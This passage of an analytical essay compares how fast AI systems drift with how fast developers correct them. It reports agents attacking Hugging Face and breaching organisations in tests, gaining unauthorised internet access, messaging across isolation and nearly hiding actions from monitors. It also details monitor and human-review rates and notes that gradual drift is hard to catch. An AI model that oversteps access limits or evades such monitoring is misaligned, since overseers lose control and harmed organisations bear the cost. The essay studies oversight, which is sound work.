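Arike and colleagues varied how long a model pursued a temporary goal, Han and colleagues varied the number of easy problems, and Shao and colleagues tested a model at regular points in its self-training. These designs show what happens as uncorrected learning builds up. None of the studies varied how often developers correct a system while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show whether more frequent correction would have prevented the change.

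The essay on optimization slack proposed a more direct test, comparing agents with frequent and rare feedback in a new situation. As proposed, the test couldn't separate the effect of how often feedback comes from the effect of how much there is, because the agent with rare feedback would also get less in total.

When an agent's aims drift steadily from their target, the total amount of correction affects the gap much more than its timing does. Suppose each learning step moves the aims one unit further from the target, and each correction removes 1% of the gap. With a correction after every step, the gap settles at about 100 units. With one after every second step, it settles at about 200. If developers instead save up the corrections and apply a hundred at once after every hundred steps, the gap swings between about 58 and 158 units, with an average of 108.

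The timing of a correction could matter more when drift reinforces itself. In the collusion game, each success encouraged more agents to join in, and in the customer-service simulation, a single refund apparently changed how the agent handled later requests. Correcting the behavior just after the first success might have stopped it from spreading, whereas two rounds later there would have been more to undo.

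A better experiment would therefore compare three groups, with one corrected often, one corrected rarely, and one given as much total correction as the first but in occasional large batches. Researchers could start from Shao and colleagues' self-training experiment and train copies of one model on the same coding tasks for 200 steps. One copy would get a small amount of safety training after every ten steps, another would get that same small amount once, at the end, and a third would get the first copy's total amount in a single batch at the end.

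The new situation would have to test ability and aims separately, or the researchers might mistake an error like neglecting the maths tool for drift. One way is to tell the agent what it did wrong and let it try again. If it made an honest mistake, it should do better the second time.

If agents corrected less often were just as able but pursued the wrong goal more often, that would support the argument from speed. If agents corrected in large batches did worse than those corrected frequently, that would show that timing itself matters. If every group pursued the wrong goal equally often, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about stand-in goals and suggest that speed isn't the main problem. If agents in every group kept pursuing the right goal, or failed to do so only where their abilities failed too, that would favour Pope's view, at least for systems of that size and for intervals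 no longer than those in the experiment.

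## How quickly deployed AI systems change and are corrected

Whether AI systems in use drift from their target depends partly on how much they change between corrections. In experiments, stored memory, new tools and further training could all change how a system behaved. AI companies publish the dates of their model releases, but much less about what their systems retain or how long problems go unnoticed. It is therefore easier to estimate how quickly systems are corrected than how quickly they change between corrections.

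### A new model every two months

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) announced that model on 24 November 2025. Over the next 302 days, Anthropic released versions 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, an average of one every 60 days. Opus 5 came out on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later.

Other leading models have come out almost as often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*, Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days later. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives 17 November as the release date of GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. At one release every 60 days, a developer would release about 150 models in the 25 years that one generation of natural selection takes in humans.

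A new release can correct faults in the previous model, but it can also introduce new ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that the company's own tests found less undesirable behaviour than in Sonnet 4.6. Older models can also stay available after a new release. TecAdmin notes that Anthropic will keep Fable 5.2 available until at least 9 November 2027, and about six newer models could come out by then. A customer who stays with an older model keeps its faults, even if developers fixed them in the next version.

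Release dates also leave out models that only a company's staff use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Employees were using some of them while the public used older models.

### Changing a system without a new release

Some developers update weights much more often. By 2025 the makers of the code editor Cursor were releasing new versions of its autocomplete model several times a day, after training on which suggestions programmers accepted. If programmers accept good code and reject bad code, these updates correct the model within hours. But if they tend to accept tidy-looking code with subtle errors, their choices act like the biased judge in a training loop, and frequent updates move the model away from what its developers want faster than occasional ones would.

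Most large chat models keep the same weights between releases, but developers can still change the filters and instructions around them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. A developer who discovers a harmful habit can therefore block it with a filter or a new instruction well before the next model is ready. The tendency remains in the weights, just as a person who keeps no sugar at home still has a taste for it.

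### What lasts after a session

ChatGPT and Claude can draw on a user's earlier conversations, and users can delete what these products have stored about them. Coding agents read instruction files stored with a project's code, and often write to them. Claude can also load "skills", which are folders of instructions, sometimes with programs, that a person or the model has written.

These stores meet the persistence condition, but most belong to one user or one company. So a habit an assistant picks up from one customer doesn't normally reach other customers unless many agents share a store or developers train a later model on the conversations.

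A new release doesn't necessarily clear these stores. If a company switches its agent to a new model but keeps the same notes, the new model starts with whatever the old one wrote. In the investment experiments, several newer models continued an older model's drift after receiving its record. So saved notes can go uncorrected for much longer than the interval between releases, which measures only how often developers correct the weights.

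### How long agents run unattended

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can work independently for hours or days. In one of its examples, reported by NDTV Profit, about 1,000 agents took 30 hours to turn a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, with limited human intervention. That is up to 30,000 hours of agent work. But Anthropic chose this example as a showcase, and mathematical work can be checked unusually reliably because a proof checker rejects any invalid step.

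Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. This commonly quoted figure is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It is easy to misread as how long the model ran without anyone checking on it.

OpenAI's researchers still have to help their agents with most long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

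An agent's failures prompt people to check its work. As agents succeed more often, people will have fewer reasons to check, and agents will probably go longer without correction.

Agents can also pass information to one another even when their developers mean to keep them apart. An investigation METR published in August 2026 found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In the terms used for culture, this is horizontal transmission. It shows that information can travel quickly through a large group of agents, but not that aims can. What the agents passed on would outlast their run only if it stayed in storage or developers trained models on it.

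### Agent-hours between releases

One way to compare the two processes is to count how much agents do between updates to their weights. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. With 60 days between releases, that gives:

30,000 agents × 24 hours × 60 days = 43.2 million agent-hours

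This is nearly 5,000 years of continuous work. The calculation assumes that the number of agents stayed constant and that all of them used one model whose weights changed only at a public release. Anthropic's unreleased models make the last assumption doubtful. The figure also leaves out Anthropic's customers.

The same agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or about two billion in 60 days. That happens to be close to Pope's estimate of 1.26 billion brain updates in a human generation, but the two numbers measure different things:

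- A brain update changes the brain. An agent's decision leaves its weights as they were, and most of what it works out disappears when the session ends.
- Pope's figure is for one brain, which builds on its own earlier learning for 20 years. The two billion decisions come from a great many separate sessions, and an average of 30,000 running at once works out at about 65,000 decisions for each place on the platform.
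- One round of selection is a single small change, whereas a new model is the result of a very large number of gradient steps.

The ratio also depends heavily on the interval between updates. If Anthropic updated the weights every two hours, agents would run for 60,000 agent-hours between updates, or 720 times fewer. But they might drift just as much if the updates used a poor signal.

A better ratio would be the number of lasting changes, such as saved notes and new tools, per check by someone who could undo them. If one agent-hour in a thousand produced such a change, 43,000 changes would build up between releases. The one in a thousand is a guess, as is Pope's assumption about how much learning enters culture.

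### When the agents help build the next model

Some of the agents' work does last, because it goes into later models. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

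凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic calculated these figures. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Two Claude models could easily make the same mistake about how much Claude contributes. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work.

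METR studied how AI assistance affected the pace of progress over 11 weeks inside Anthropic. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

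Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Employees polled informally thought the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's faster work doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company.

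If AI speeds up research and research improves AI, the process might keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would happen. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Better algorithms affect further progress in two ways, which add up to:

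total feedback = s + r × c

Each letter is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. s is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of finding new ones, c is the effect of better algorithms on AI ability, and r is the effect of AI ability on the rate of finding new algorithms. Progress accelerates without more researchers or computing power only if the total is above one.

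If s is 0.4, c is 0.5 and r is 0.8, the total is 0.8. Each doubling of efficiency then lowers the growth rate by 13%, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them. If r rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1, and each doubling raises the growth rate by 7%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on a common index of AI ability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9%, based on how much AI engineers reportedly benefit from coding agents. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough but has been getting stronger. METR later found that the pace had doubled, which is compatible with their conclusion because Anthropic's computing power was also still growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, another September 2026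 paper, warns that visible speed is a poor guide to whether progress is self-amplifying. In its model, self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be fast without it.

These studies measure abilities, not aims, so none of them shows value drift. But faster research can change the balance between how quickly models change and how quickly they are corrected. If models improve twice as fast but releases still come every 60 days, safety tests have to cover twice as much change each time. AI could speed up the tests too. In one week of July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety. Of the computing used by AI-driven research, about 12% went to safety. OpenAI reports that its documented staff time on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September. It is hard to tell from such inputs whether correction is keeping up, especially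 as some safety research needs people more than computers.

### How soon developers stepped in

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused training of frontier models and moved resources to safety. The pause in training models for release lasted two weeks.

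OpenAI responded much faster the next time. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, so the pause began on the day of the incident. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the weaknesses they found.

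Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April. On 31 August it announced that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The public dates don't show when its staff first noticed the breaches, so we can't calculate its response time as we can for OpenAI.

All of these incidents happened in testing or training, not in ordinary products, but they show that a developer can stop its most capable systems within a day of finding a problem. Nobody can pause human culture while selection catches up. Pausing training delays any correction that needs new weights, but it stops the systems from changing further while people investigate.

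### Correction depends on noticing

Developers can watch AI systems closely, which is the strongest evidence that they can correct the systems faster than the systems drift. Anthropic says that an automated monitor checks every action by its internal agents before the action takes effect. In August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. Byrnes's Ev had no such monitor while she was away. Combined with fixed weights and memories that people can erase, this monitoring should prevent many harmful gaps like those that culture could open in humans.

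People see very little of this activity, though. A second system reviews transcripts after the agents have acted, flags about 100,000 a week and sends about 50 to human reviewers. Business Today reports that it flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the agents must produce 50 to 100 million a week, of which human reviewers receive about one in every one to two million.

If they picked their 50 transcripts a week at random, they would find a habit present in one of every 100,000 transcripts about once in 2,000 weeks. They therefore depend on the automated system to pick out the cases that matter. It may do well at catching an attempted break-in, which looks wrong in a single transcript. A slow change in what agents favour is harder to catch if each step looks reasonable. Anthropic says it also designed the system to detect gradual changes across many agents, but the number of blocked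 actions doesn't show how many of these changes the system misses.

Other kinds of checking are also becoming harder. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified this. By late October, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In its own tests, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This is some reassurance about the most obvious kind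 of escape.

People can also disagree for months about whether a danger sign has appeared. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's researchers hadn't expected Anthropic's progress to accelerate so much. The acceleration was much harder to see without data on unreleased models.

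A fault in the weights lasts until someone notices it and a new model fixes it. If developers notice the fault at a random point in a 60-day release cycle and can fix it by the next release, they wait 30 days on average. A fault that takes nine days to notice, as OpenAI's did in July, then lasts 39 days. Halving the release interval would cut this to 24 days. But a fault that takes 300 days to notice would last 330 days, and halving the interval would shorten that by only 15 days. The fault would also have passed through about five releases before anyone noticed it, and developers might have trained some of those models on the faulty outputs of earlier ones.
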